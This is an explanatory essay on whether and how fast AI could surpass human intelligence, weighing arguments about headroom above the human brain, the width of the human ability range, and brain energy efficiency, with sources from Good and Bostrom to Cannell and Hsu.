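# How far and how fast AI could rise above human intelligence: the arguments from headroom and from overtaken abilities

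## What is claimed, and the terms needed to judge it

Superintelligence usually means artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best people at nearly every intellectual task. Since the 1950s, mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have argued about whether engineers can build such a system and, if so, how long AI would take to go from ordinary human ability to well beyond it. Much of the argument rests on two observations. The human brain seems far from perfect as a thinking machine, which suggests that something could think better. Engineers have also built machines that overtook people or animals at particular abilities, sometimes soon after work began. People who draw opposite conclusions from these observations often mean different things by "fast" and "far above".

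### From Good to Bostrom

In 1951, Alan Turing expected that machine thinking, once started, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline of early arguments).

The British statistician I. J. Good made an argument about cost in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, he wrote, but only about a million of those years involved creatures in human form. He inferred that the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine equal to a baby would then cost many times more, and one equal to "the baby Newton" would cost only a small percentage more than that. Good allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling below gifted human standards, though he thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists.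 He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

Good's best-known paper on the subject is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which most later writers date to 1965. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quoted that passage when he popularised the name "Singularity" for the event. Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) relied largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. In it, he said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

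Good's date passed without such a machine, and the period Vinge predicted has not ended. Neither fact is much evidence about speed, because a forecaster can be wrong by decades about when AI gets near the human level and still be right about how fast it improves from there. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considered the distances between levels of intelligence instead of dates. In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), he drew a line of intelligence on which the village idiot and Einstein are almost side by side. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used that picture in *Superintelligence* (2014) and asked how long a machine at the human level would take to become radically superintelligent.

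### Three claims that can come apart

The headroom claim is that intelligence much higher than ours is possible. Headroom is the gap between the best human performance and the best possible performance, on one task or in general.

The crossing claim is that AI will pass quickly through the human range on a task. That range runs from beginner or low human performance to the best human performance, and the crossing time is how long AI takes to go from the bottom of the range to above its top.

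The overtaking claim generalises from the history of technology: engineered systems tend to surpass what evolution built soon after engineers take up an ability.

Chess has headroom above the best human, but programs did not cross the human range quickly. The best programs are superhuman, meaning better than the best human at the task. Berg's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* covers games between programs rated from 2,901 to 3,496, when the world champion was rated 2,872. The forecasting group AI Impacts estimates in *The range of human intelligence* that chess programs took roughly forty years to get from a rating of 1,300 to 2,800. The opposite could happen on an exam where the best candidates score 98%. A machine could go from guesswork to 98% within a year and then have only two points left to gain.

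Whether a machine overtook people "soon" depends on the timescale used. In draughts (checkers), AI Impacts counts 42 years from a 1952 program that could challenge a respectable amateur to 1994, when the program Chinook beat the second-highest-rated player in history. That is very short compared with the time evolution took to produce a brain, but it is a whole working life for a person who has to plan around the result. The overtaking claim can therefore hold where the crossing claim fails. It can also fail where headroom is real, since physics may permit a device that engineers will not find for centuries. The record of past overtakings covers abilities that engineers chose to work on, often because they could see how to start, so it gives weaker support to forecasts about other abilities.

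Recursive self-improvement is AI speeding up the research that makes better AI, so that each gain helps produce the next. It is the basis of a separate argument for rapid progress and the mechanism behind Good's intelligence explosion.

None of the three claims needs it. The headroom claim concerns what is possible, whoever does the building, and the overtaking claim draws on machines that people designed. For the crossing claim a rough equation helps:

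crossing time = width of the human range ÷ rate of progress

Recursive self-improvement would raise the rate. The crossing claim in its pure form is that the width is small enough for human engineers working at a steady pace to get AI across quickly, even without recursive self-improvement.

Bostrom's own forecast leans the other way. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group post on the relevant chapter, gives his model as

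rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

where optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expects the effort to climb steeply after "crossover", the point at which the AI itself does most of the work on its own improvement. The post's author sets the argument out in ten steps and doubts that it holds, chiefly because nothing in it shows that crossover is near. That is an objection to recursive self-improvement as a source of speed. A reader can accept it in full and still believe that the human range is narrow.

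### What "rapid" has meant

Good explained "explosive" as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science", which gives no duration. Vinge wrote that humanity would be in a post-human era "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the first superhuman machine. Bostrom defined a fast takeoff as one that takes minutes to days, a moderate one as taking months or years, and a slow one as taking decades or centuries. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely and did not rule out a slow one. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) wrote only that human-level AI would lead "fairly rapidly" to systems far beyond humanity as a whole.

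Critics have mostly attacked the shortest timescales. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* calls a rise from clearly sub-human to obviously superhuman ability in days or hours "simply absurd", arguing that scientific and engineering projects do not move that fast. The essay *Intermediate Superintelligence* considers the stage at which AI modestly exceeds people across almost all economically meaningful tasks, and expects it to last for years, "if not decades".

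Some of this disagreement is about what will happen, and some of it comes from timing different things. Bostrom times the rise from the human level to far above it. Crossing time runs from the level of a beginner to just above that of a champion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* times the technology that comes out of AI research labour, and predicts that decades of scientific and technological development will fit into years or months. A forty-year crossing in chess is therefore compatible with a takeoff of a few months from human-level general intelligence. The natural comparison for the crossing claim is the record in single skills, where AI Impacts found crossing times on the order of decades. A general crossing in a few years would be rapid by that standard but far slower than Vinge's day or two.

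### Why the scale decides how large a gap looks

Writers on this subject measure the distance between levels of intelligence in at least three ways. Yudkowsky uses brain design, and calls the distance between the village idiot and Einstein "tiny, in the space of brain designs" because both have the same parts. AI Impacts distinguishes two other measures, performance on tasks and the effort needed to build a machine that performs at a given level. These measures can give very different results. AI Impacts points out that a brain-dead person often has much the same brain architecture as a healthy one, yet nobody concludes that an AI at the brain-dead person's level would be easy to bring up to the healthy person's. Crossing time depends on effort, so closeness in design supports the crossing claim only with a further argument that small changes in design are easy to find.

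Performance has scales of its own. The most useful for games is the Elo rating, named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo. It turns the difference between two players' ratings into an expected score, with a win worth 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, gives the formula for player A, with rating Ra, against player B, with rating Rb:

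expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

When a player rated 2,800 faces one rated 2,400, the exponent is −400/400 = −1, and the stronger player's expected score is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. That is about 91 points from 100 games. The expected score depends only on the difference between the ratings, so a player rated 1,200 has the same expected score against one rated 800.

The number 400 is a convention. Course notes for the University at Buffalo's *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024) trace it to the US Chess Federation's habit of treating 200 points as the width of a class; Elo chose his constant so that a lead of one class gives an expected score of roughly 75%. The notes also report László Mérő's proposal to use that 75% advantage as a unit of skill in any human activity. Ten of these units separate a beginner rated 800 from a world champion rated 2,800. The count can be used to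 compare the range of human skill in two games, but not to determine how many units lie above the champion.

Even within chess, the size of a rating point can change. In March 2024 the world chess federation, FIDE, compressed its ratings because results no longer matched its tables. Under the rule Milvang describes, a player rated 1,000 moved to 1,400, while players rated 2,000 or more kept their ratings. The gap between that player and a champion rated 2,800 fell from 1,800 points to 1,400, though nobody's play had changed. Ratings also come from results within one pool of players, so Berg's figures for computer programs and for people are only loosely comparable. Near perfect play, ratings may stop distinguishing between players at all. Berg found that evenly matched programs drew between 46% and 84% of their games, with more draws at higher ratings, and two players who always draw get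 the same rating however deep their analysis goes.

The same difficulty arises with test scores, where it matters more for present AI systems because many of their results are percentages. A rise in accuracy from 90% to 99% is a gain of nine percentage points and also a tenfold cut in errors, from ten in a hundred to one. The table adds a third interpretation, which applies the Elo formula by treating each question as an opponent and each right answer as a win.

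| Rise in accuracy | Percentage points gained | Errors divided by | Equivalent Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 90% | 40 | 5 | 382 |
| 90% to 99% | 9 | 10 | 417 |
| 99% to 99.9% | 0.9 | 10 | 402 |

The gains seem to shrink down the table when measured in percentage points, but stay about the same size when measured in errors or Elo points. A plot of the percentages will therefore show AI slowing down as it nears the top of a test, while a plot of the errors may show no slowdown. Which plot is right depends on the use. The last percentage point hardly matters for a student's grade, but a system that has to carry out a thousand steps in a row without a mistake needs its error rate to fall by orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

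IQ fails in a more basic way. Test makers give questions to a large sample of people, rank the results, and assign numbers so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 15. An IQ of 130 means a result better than about 98% of people, not 30% more intelligence than average, and the method does not guarantee that the step from 100 to 115 is the same amount of ability as the step from 130 to 145. Far above the top of the human range, the numbers lose their meaning because there is nobody left to rank. On the usual bell curve, an IQ of 200 would belong to about one person in 76 billion, which is several times the number of people now alive. If a machine answers every question correctly, its score does not show how much harder the questions could have been before it got one wrong. Vinge thought in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation "could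 probably max any written intelligence test in existence". AI Impacts conclude that no general measure is meaningful across all possible minds, and fall back on what they call an intuitive spectrum.

Speed, at least, can be measured in units. Vinge used "weak superhumanity" for a mind like ours that runs much faster, and "strong superhumanity" for one that is better in some further way. He asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight. A machine that does a clerk's work a million times faster may still solve only the kinds of problem the clerk can.

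### The four positions

There are four positions to weigh. One is the general headroom claim, that human intelligence is far below the possible maximum because the brain evolved under constraints that engineers do not share. Another is the crossing claim, that machines will pass quickly from ordinary to exceptional human ability because the differences between people are small compared with those between people and other animals.

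The opposing view to the crossing claim is that intelligence is factorised, meaning it consists of several abilities that engineers must improve one by one and that improve at different speeds, so no single advance improves them all. The remaining position disputes the headroom claim, holding that many important tasks leave little room to outperform the best humans, however capable the machine. *Intermediate Superintelligence* raises this as a possibility, noting that computers outperform people by an astronomical margin in multiplication but by a much smaller one in chess.

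## The case that human intelligence is far below the possible maximum

Several independent arguments support the headroom claim. They concern how the human brain evolved, the limits living cells impose on it, how much people differ, and how experts think. The most detailed objections come from the physics of computation. A more philosophical objection is that people can already reason about anything.

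### Evolution stopped early

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described humans as "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization" (quoted in Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes*). He wrote that we filled that niche because we got there first.

His argument depends on technology changing much faster than brains. Brains change over hundreds of thousands of years because genes spread slowly, while technology can change within a lifetime because people copy one another. Once a species became clever enough to accumulate inventions, its technology advanced quickly while its brain stayed almost the same. Farming began roughly 12,000 years ago, so today's particle physicists have much the same brains as the first farmers. There was no time for natural selection to raise intelligence further. Our intelligence is therefore evidence of the minimum that a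 civilisation needs, and it would be a coincidence if that minimum were also close to the maximum possible.

"Stupidest possible" is probably too strong. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, and for most of that time nobody farmed. If people 200,000 years ago were as intelligent as people are now, something other than intelligence delayed civilisation, perhaps climate or low population density. In that case, our ancestors may long have been above the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation, though that would not put them anywhere near the maximum possible.

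Natural selection favours more intelligence only while it helps parents leave more surviving children, despite its disadvantages. A brain uses a lot of energy, a large head makes birth dangerous and a long childhood delays reproduction. Human ancestors may have been close to the point where these disadvantages balanced the benefits, which could also explain why their intelligence stopped increasing. But that point depends on the anatomy and food supply of an ape, which don't constrain engineers building a computer.

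The argument is stronger for abilities that humans acquired recently than for older ones. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, describes the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, an online debate about his work. He argues that nothing new in it has had much time to evolve, apart from changes in size and in the length of childhood. The basic circuits for seeing and moving are far older, so selection has had far longer to refine them. Algebra and contract law are recent skills that rely on brain circuits that evolved long before them. Cannell thinks that the brain is close to the best that engineers could build with the energy it uses, but his essay *Brain Efficiency* makes an exception for tasks such as multiplying large numbers, where he calls the case for inefficiency "quite strong".

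In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich dispute the idea that natural selection will make AI systems selfish, but they think it foolish to suppose that nothing could surpass human intelligence, because the brain is an evolved organ with severe limits on its computing power, speed and memory.

### The limits of living cells

Muehlhauser lists several of these limits in *Plenty of Room Above Us*. Axons, the long fibres that carry signals between nerve cells, transmit at 75 metres a second or slower, and he puts machine signals at about four million times that speed. His ratio uses the speed of light, 300 million metres a second. Signals in a computer's wires travel at roughly half the speed of light, which would halve the ratio, but many axons are also much slower than 75 metres a second. A participant in the *$250 prize* debate puts axons at 0.5 to 10 metres a second and electricity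 in a wire at 250 million metres a second, which would make the wire between 25 million and 500 million times faster.

The brain is also limited to about 100 sequential steps a second, because a group of neurons needs about 10 milliseconds to collect a few incoming signals and pass on its own. Muehlhauser, following a 1982 paper by the computer scientists Feldman and Ballard, concludes that the brain cannot rapidly do anything that needs more than 100 steps in sequence. It compensates by doing an enormous number of things at once. A processor running at a billion cycles a second can take a billion sequential steps in that second, and engineers can also run many processors side by side.

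The simplest constraint on human intelligence is the size of the brain. A baby's skull has to pass through the birth canal, and the body has to feed the adult brain, whereas a computer can be big enough to fill a building.

Biology may not be able to relax these limits much. According to Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better*, smaller components could in principle make a brain more powerful, but the human axon may already be at or near its physical limit. Vinge's example of a dog with a thousand years to think suggests that faster hardware alone does not produce better thinking. Muehlhauser's list shows that a machine using methods like the brain's could run them faster, in longer sequences and on a larger scale, but someone has to find those methods first.

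The two entries about software on his list have proved less accurate so far. He expected engineers to design machines from the start to approximate ideal Bayesian reasoning, which revises each belief in exact proportion to the evidence. Today's leading systems are neural networks that learn largely from human writing and pick up human errors along with the knowledge. He also expected machines to inspect and edit their own thinking. Developers can freely copy and alter a neural network, but they understand only a little of how it reaches its answers.

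### Rare people, and what lies beyond them

Human brains all use about the same amount of power, yet people differ greatly in what they achieve. A comment on *Brain Efficiency* gives the example of the mathematician John von Neumann, whose brain was far more productive than most without using significantly more energy. This is good evidence that there is room above the average person. But headroom means room above the best human performance, and von Neumann may be an example of that performance. Showing that intelligence could exceed that of exceptional people takes another argument, and the physicist Stephen Hsu has offered one based on genetics.

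Hsu (2014), in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits*, estimates that roughly 10,000 genetic variants account for the normal variation in cognitive ability, and that most of the genetic variation is additive, meaning that the small effects add up. In an essay for Nautilus, he estimated the ability of a person with the favourable version of every variant. The number of extra favourable variants needed to raise a person by one standard deviation, or 15 IQ points, is proportional to the square root of the total, and he put it at about 100. A person with all 10,000 would therefore be about 100 standard deviations above average, which Hsu described as an IQ of more than 1,000.

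A coin-tossing model gives the same answer and exposes an assumption. Suppose that each person tosses 10,000 fair coins and that heads stands for the favourable version. The average is 5,000 heads and the standard deviation is 50, so a person with all heads is 5,000 ÷ 50 = 100 standard deviations above the average. Hsu's own paper, however, describes the variants as moderately rare and mostly harmful. Most people therefore already have the favourable version in most places, and the coins are biased towards heads. If a share p of the population has the favourable version of each of N variants, the distance from the average to the maximum is

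√N × √((1 − p) / p) standard deviations.

With N = 10,000, a share of 50% gives 100 standard deviations, 90% gives about 33, and 99% gives about 10.

It is also unclear how far the genetic effects keep adding up. Hsu's paper treats height as another mostly additive trait, so the same reasoning should apply to it. One standard deviation of adult male height is about 7 centimetres, so 100 of them would add seven metres. A man's bones and heart would fail long before he reached the resulting height of almost nine metres, because changes that are harmless one at a time begin to interfere with one another. Freethought Blogs' *Superbrains will not come out of a test tube* (2016) mocks Hsu's plan on similar grounds, describing it as turning the knob on each gene up to its maximum. The post also objects that nobody knows what an IQ of 1,000 means, and Hsu concedes that it may mean nothing.

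These objections still allow a smaller claim, that the possible maximum is above anyone who has lived so far. About 100 billion people have ever lived, and if intelligence follows the usual bell curve, the most able of them would be about 6.7 standard deviations above average, with an IQ of roughly 200. Even the lowest of the three estimates, 10 standard deviations, is higher than that. It requires the effects to keep adding up for only a few standard deviations beyond people who have existed, which is far easier to believe than 90 or more. Those people were also a limited number of chance combinations, and it would be surprising if the best possible one were already among them.

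Hsu also gives evidence that more ability still helps among very able people. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth followed children who scored in the top 1% on a university entrance test before age 13. About one child in 10,000 scores as high as the top fifth of this group. By middle age, the top fifth were six times as likely as the bottom fifth to hold a patent, 18 times as likely to have a doctorate in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and almost eight times as likely to have tenure in one of those fields at a leading research university. High early scores also bring better schools and more attention, so ability may not explain the whole difference. Still, there is no sign in these figures of a level above which more ability stops helping.

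Hsu's other example is weaker evidence. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau ranked theorists on a scale where each additional point meant a tenfold drop in impact. He put Einstein at 0.5, Bohr and Dirac at 1, and himself first at 2.5 and later at 2. The scale measures impact, which exaggerates differences in ability because the first person to make a discovery gets nearly all the credit for it.

### Experts and forecasters

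Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017) approaches the question through research on human experts. It treats intelligence as the ability to learn, from as little observation as possible, which actions will best achieve a goal. Experts work out what to do by recognising a situation as one of a familiar type or, when it is unfamiliar, by simulating in their heads what might happen next.

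One of Sotala's examples is a fire officer who took a crew into a house to put out what looked like a kitchen fire. The water had little effect, the room was too hot and the fire was strangely quiet. The officer ordered everyone out without knowing why, and the floor collapsed moments later, because the fire was in a basement he did not know about. Years of practice had taught him what a kitchen fire should be like, and this one did not match. Sotala argues that a machine could learn the same kind of pattern from more cases than any person sees in a career, and could notice features that people miss. He argues that roughly human-like models of the world would be enough for superhuman performance, so he does not need to assume that the machine thinks in some alien and better way.

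Sotala's evidence on simulation comes from the Good Judgment Project, a contest in which volunteers estimated the probability of political events. The project graded them by Brier score, which measures the gap between the stated probabilities and what happened. On the version Sotala uses, 0 is perfect and random guessing gets 0.5. After the first year the best participants, the "superforecasters", scored 0.25, against 0.37 for the others, and after the second year they scored 0.07. They also forecast events 300 days ahead more accurately than the others did 100 days ahead. Most of them had no special knowledge of the subjects.

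The superforecasters' method was slow. When the project asked whether tests on Yasser Arafat's remains would find polonium, a superforecaster named Bill Flack first looked up whether polonium could survive in a body for that long. He then listed how it could have got there, including poisoning by Israel, poisoning by a Palestinian rival and someone planting it after his death, and began investigating what each would require. A person has to work through the parts of such a question one at a time while keeping the whole in mind. Sotala suggests that an AI could give each part to a separate process and have a central process combine the results.

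The contest shows that ordinary forecasters were well below what was possible. It is weaker evidence that the best forecasters were, because a machine could have improved on the superforecasters by at most 0.07 on those questions. Any larger gain would have to come from harder questions, on which the superforecasters do worse, and some of those may be too chaotic for any person or machine to answer. Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but argues that this doesn't mean humans are close to them.

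He also says that expertise needs quick, clear feedback to develop. Weather forecasters, chess masters and test pilots get it, and they become very good. Parole officers, stockbrokers and clinical psychologists often never learn whether a judgement was right, and long experience does not make them much better than beginners. A machine working from the same records would also lack that feedback. It might do much better than human experts in those professions, because they do poorly, or hardly any better, because the available information does not contain the answer.

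### Does physics leave any room?

So far the arguments have assumed that better hardware is possible. The natural place to test that is the lowest energy cost that physics allows. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

E = k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, the result is 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second. If it worked at Landauer's limit it could therefore erase

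20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

That number is an upper limit, and the brain may do far less. The physicist Jared Kaplan, in an interview recorded by Open Philanthropy, compared such estimates to using the world's population as an upper limit on the number of fraudulent votes in an American election.

How far the brain is from the physical limit on energy efficiency depends on how much computation it does. Cannell estimates that it has about 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, the junctions between neurons, and that each passes on a signal about once every two seconds, for a total of 10¹⁴ synaptic events a second. At the minimum energy physically required to erase a bit, the brain uses enough energy for about 70 million erasures per event. If each event involved only a few bits, the brain would be using more than ten million times the necessary energy. Yudkowsky has put the gap at a factor of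 about a million.

Cannell argues that the gap almost disappears once the calculation includes everything a working computer has to do. Landauer's minimum is about 0.02 electronvolts (a unit of energy), and a switch that uses so little is wrong almost half the time. At 0.1 electronvolts it fails about once in a hundred operations, and it becomes reliable only at around 1 electronvolt. In Cannell's account, a synapse also does more than a switch, because it multiplies the incoming signal by a stored strength. It does this using physical quantities that are subject to random noise, and he calculates that a precise result requires about 100,000 charged particles. Across the brain this comes to between 0.1 and 1 watt. Sending signals along the brain's wiring adds up to another watt. Since Cannell allows the brain a power budget of only 10 watts, he concludes that it is within about a factor of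 ten of the limit for its size.

He explains the brain's slowness in the same way. Power use rises with the number of operations per second, so a brain-like circuit that uses 10 watts at the brain's speed would use about 10 megawatts if it ran a million times faster. On this view, evolution produced a huge memory and a slow clock because that is the best use of 10 watts.

If Cannell is right that the brain is already near the limit, most progress in chips will be over by the time machines match the brain. A gap of six orders of magnitude would instead leave chip makers about two decades of further progress after that point, at the pace when he wrote.

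Critics dispute each of the costs.

| Operation | Cannell's minimum | Critics' figure |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit reliably | about 1 electronvolt | about 0.02 electronvolts |
| Multiplying two 8-bit numbers | about 6,000 electronvolts | less than 0.32 electronvolts |
| Sending one bit one millimetre | about 10 femtojoules | about 0.05 femtojoules |

The first two replies come from *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*. Holding a bit reliably takes more energy, but in principle a device can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. Physics also doesn't require multiplication to use noisy physical quantities, since a digital circuit can do the same job. The post adds that moving information requires no minimum amount of energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any.

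The figure for sending a bit comes from a contest that followed, described in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*. One of the four winners calculated the heat lost in 100 metres of commercial coaxial cable carrying a 5-gigahertz signal, and found that sending a bit took about 200 times less energy than Cannell's supposed minimum. The contest's organiser had been sympathetic enough to Cannell's ideas to give a talk on them. The debate left him "much more skeptical", though he still found many of the points about design trade-offs sensible.

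Another participant in the *$250 prize* debate made a simpler argument. When a signal crosses a synapse, the cell releases about 10,000 molecules and then has to pump them back. Thousands of charged atoms also flow through the membrane and have to be pumped out again. Each step wastes energy, so it is hard to see how the whole process could be close to the minimum energy use. Cannell answered that a synapse also stores and updates its own strength, which takes more work than sending one bit. The critic replied that this did not explain why the process needs 10,000 molecules.

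Physicists interviewed by Open Philanthropy agree with the critics, though the interviews do not refer to Cannell. In *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel thinks it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near Landauer's limit. In *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert points to the complicated machinery that a neuron uses to send a single bit along an axon.

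Cannell eventually agreed that he should speak of "limits for conventional computation", meaning computation that turns the energy of each operation into heat, as it does in brains and present chips. That qualification makes his claim much more plausible. Coaxial cable is far too thick to wire a brain with, and very few people work on reversible computers, which would recover their energy. But a limit on what engineers can currently build does not settle whether human intelligence is far below the possible maximum.

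### Efficiency is not size

Even if Cannell were right about every watt, his argument would only limit how much thinking a machine can do with a given amount of energy. It would not limit the energy. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains:

100,000,000 ÷ 20 = 5,000,000.

A machine could also use far more power than a brain and still be worth running. One participant in the *$250 prize* debate observed that if an AI matched a person but used 1,000 times the power of a brain, its electricity would still cost less than the minimum wage. The machine would need 20 kilowatts, which costs $3 an hour at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Cannell largely agreed, but pointed out that efficiency matters a great deal for robots and that all the world's power would run only about 250 million such machines.

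Cannell expects better software and more brain-like chips to cut the power needed to run a brain-sized agent to about 10 watts, at which point the world could support up to a trillion of them. He disagrees with Yudkowsky about how much a machine can improve by rewriting itself on the hardware it already has. If a trillion tireless workers count as superhuman, Cannell's position still leaves plenty of headroom.

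It is less certain that greater size also improves thinking. Five million brains' worth of power could run five million ordinary minds, but some cities already have that many people. Engineers would have to make the extra hardware work together to produce one mind much better than any of those, and adding more parts does not guarantee that. For example, by the figures in *Brain Efficiency*, the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, the part of the brain most associated with complex thought, while a human has about 20 billion.

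### Are people already universal reasoners?

Some people accept that machines can be larger and faster but deny that they can be more intelligent in any deeper way. They point out that a person with pen, paper and enough time can carry out any procedure that a computer can, and that people invented mathematics and quantum physics even though nothing in their evolution prepared them for either. On this view, a species either has general reasoning, as humans do, or lacks it, as chimpanzees do. A machine might therefore reach an answer sooner than humans but could never reach one that humans couldn't.

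Part of this is true. Computer scientists call a system universal if it can run any program, given unlimited time and memory. Even very simple devices are universal in this sense, and an ant's brain may be too, yet ants can't prove theorems. In practice, what matters is how much a thinker can do in a lifetime with the memory it has.

Differences between people are a bigger problem for the objection. If every healthy adult is a universal reasoner, then anyone with a library and unlimited time should be able to invent quantum mechanics, which is hard to believe. If only some people are, there must be a level of ability at which universality begins, and nobody has said where it is. If reasoning ability instead comes in degrees, there is no obvious reason why the cleverest human should be at the maximum.

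Another problem with the objection is that being able to follow a procedure doesn't mean being able to find one. A patient student can check a long proof line by line, but discovering it requires choosing a promising route among a vast number of useless ones. Pen and paper help much less with that.

If the objection is correct, machines can only ever be faster than us. But a mind a million times faster would do a thousand years of thinking in about nine hours. If it also never got tired and could keep a whole library in view at once, people would have little reason to care that they could, in principle, have reached the same results.

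### Problems that grow exponentially

Mathematics also limits what speed can achieve. Reginald Raye's *Universal Limits on Intelligence* collects results that apply to every reasoner, whether evolved or engineered. The most important in practice concerns problems, such as scheduling and planning, in which the number of possibilities grows exponentially.

Suppose, for example, that someone has to choose the best combination from a list of n projects. Each project is either in or out, so there are 2ⁿ combinations. If a machine that checks them one by one becomes a million times faster, it can handle only 20 more projects in the same time, because 2²⁰ is about a million. Using the power of five million brains instead of one would add about 22.

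For many such problems, a computer can check a proposed answer quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds an answer quickly. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP. If it is true, no amount of intelligence will solve the worst cases efficiently.

However, people and good programs solve such problems with rules of thumb that find a good answer most of the time, without checking every possibility. The theory places no general limit on how much better those rules can become in ordinary cases. Even when exponential growth makes perfection impossible, a program can still perform far better than the best human. The number of possible chess games, for example, grows exponentially with their length, and no program has searched them all, but the best programs are rated hundreds of points above any human player.

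Raye also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can work out from a program's code what the program will do, so a superintelligence could not always predict another one, or even itself. Another limit he cites is the speed of light, which restricts how quickly the parts of a large computer can communicate. These limits all apply to people too, and the theorems don't show that we are close to them. Raye accepts that there is "a great deal of room above us", although he thinks the brain is near its physical limits. A machine could gain an advantage just by making better use of the information people already have, connecting fields that few specialists read together, and avoiding fatigue and the limits of human working memory.

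### Room and speed

Even if intelligence can rise far above the human level, we can infer very little from that about how soon it will. Hsu's ideal genome, if it is possible, was also possible in the Stone Age, when nobody could have produced it. Cannell expects mostly smooth progress leading to a radical transformation around 2048, while Yudkowsky expects a sudden jump, and we can't tell which of them is right from how much energy a synapse uses. The pace depends largely on how quickly companies can make chips and how quickly researchers find better algorithms. In the *$250 prize* debate, Cannell named chip production as a tighter constraint than electricity.

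Some of the work also has to happen outside the computer. Raye points out that no amount of observational data can answer some questions of cause and effect, so even the most intelligent machine would sometimes have to run an experiment. If that experiment is a drug trial, the machine has to wait for the patients to respond, however fast it thinks.

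## The case that machines will pass quickly from ordinary to exceptional human ability

The best-known argument that AI will pass quickly from ordinary to exceptional human ability began as a drawing in Yudkowsky's lectures. He would first show the everyday view of intelligence as a line with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. He then showed a second line, on which a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all stand near the left-hand end, with a long empty stretch to their right. Someone who pictures the second line may expect AI to pass the village idiot and Einstein almost at once, instead of spending a long time between them as the first line suggests.

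That expectation depends on four steps:

1. Healthy human brains all share one design.
2. The difference in design between the village idiot and Einstein is therefore tiny compared with the difference between a chimpanzee and the village idiot.
3. By the time engineers have raised a machine from the chimpanzee's level to the village idiot's, they have done almost all the design work that Einstein's level requires.
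4. They will therefore cover the remaining distance in very little time.

In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky supports the first two steps by naming parts that both men have: a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. He describes any genetic differences between them as minor "engine tweaks". But chimpanzees also have all three parts, so the argument needs some other reason to think that people differ from one another only in small ways.

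Yudkowsky (2006) had already given one, in a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. If an adaptation needs ten genes working together, and half the population has each gene, only one individual in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, will have the complete set, so the adaptation will almost never work. If 99% have each gene, about 90% will have the set. A new gene that depends on older ones is therefore useful only once the older ones are nearly universal. This means that complicated machinery, such as a robin's wings, has to be common to the whole species, though individuals can still differ in details such as how smooth their feathers are.

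By this reasoning, Einstein can't have had a complicated mental organ that the village idiot lacked. Yudkowsky compared the differences that intelligence tests pick up to "millimeter height differences among a species of giants". The biological argument is persuasive for machinery with many interdependent parts. But people could still differ in simpler ways, such as the size of a brain region or the speed of a signal, and the argument doesn't show how much those differences affect what a person can do.

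### A claim about space and a claim about time

The 2008 essay is mostly about the empty stretch to the right of Einstein. Yudkowsky recalls that when he showed the drawing at a conference in 2006, Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, told him that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky was speechless, because he reserved that end of the line for things like a Jupiter Brain, an imaginary computer the size of a planet. He wrote that human brains evolved for hunting and for arguing over the meat, so it is remarkable that one of them could do physics at all. If an important insight takes five minutes, a person who is awake for 16 hours a day has time for 5,760 of them in a month, far more than anyone has.

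All of this supports the headroom claim, but it doesn't show how fast AI will improve. Even if the village idiot and Einstein are close together on a very long scale of intelligence, engineers might still need fifty years to get AI from one level to the other.

Steps 3 and 4 make the drawing a claim about time, and many readers understood it that way. In a 2017 summary of the argument, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that AI might match an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day.

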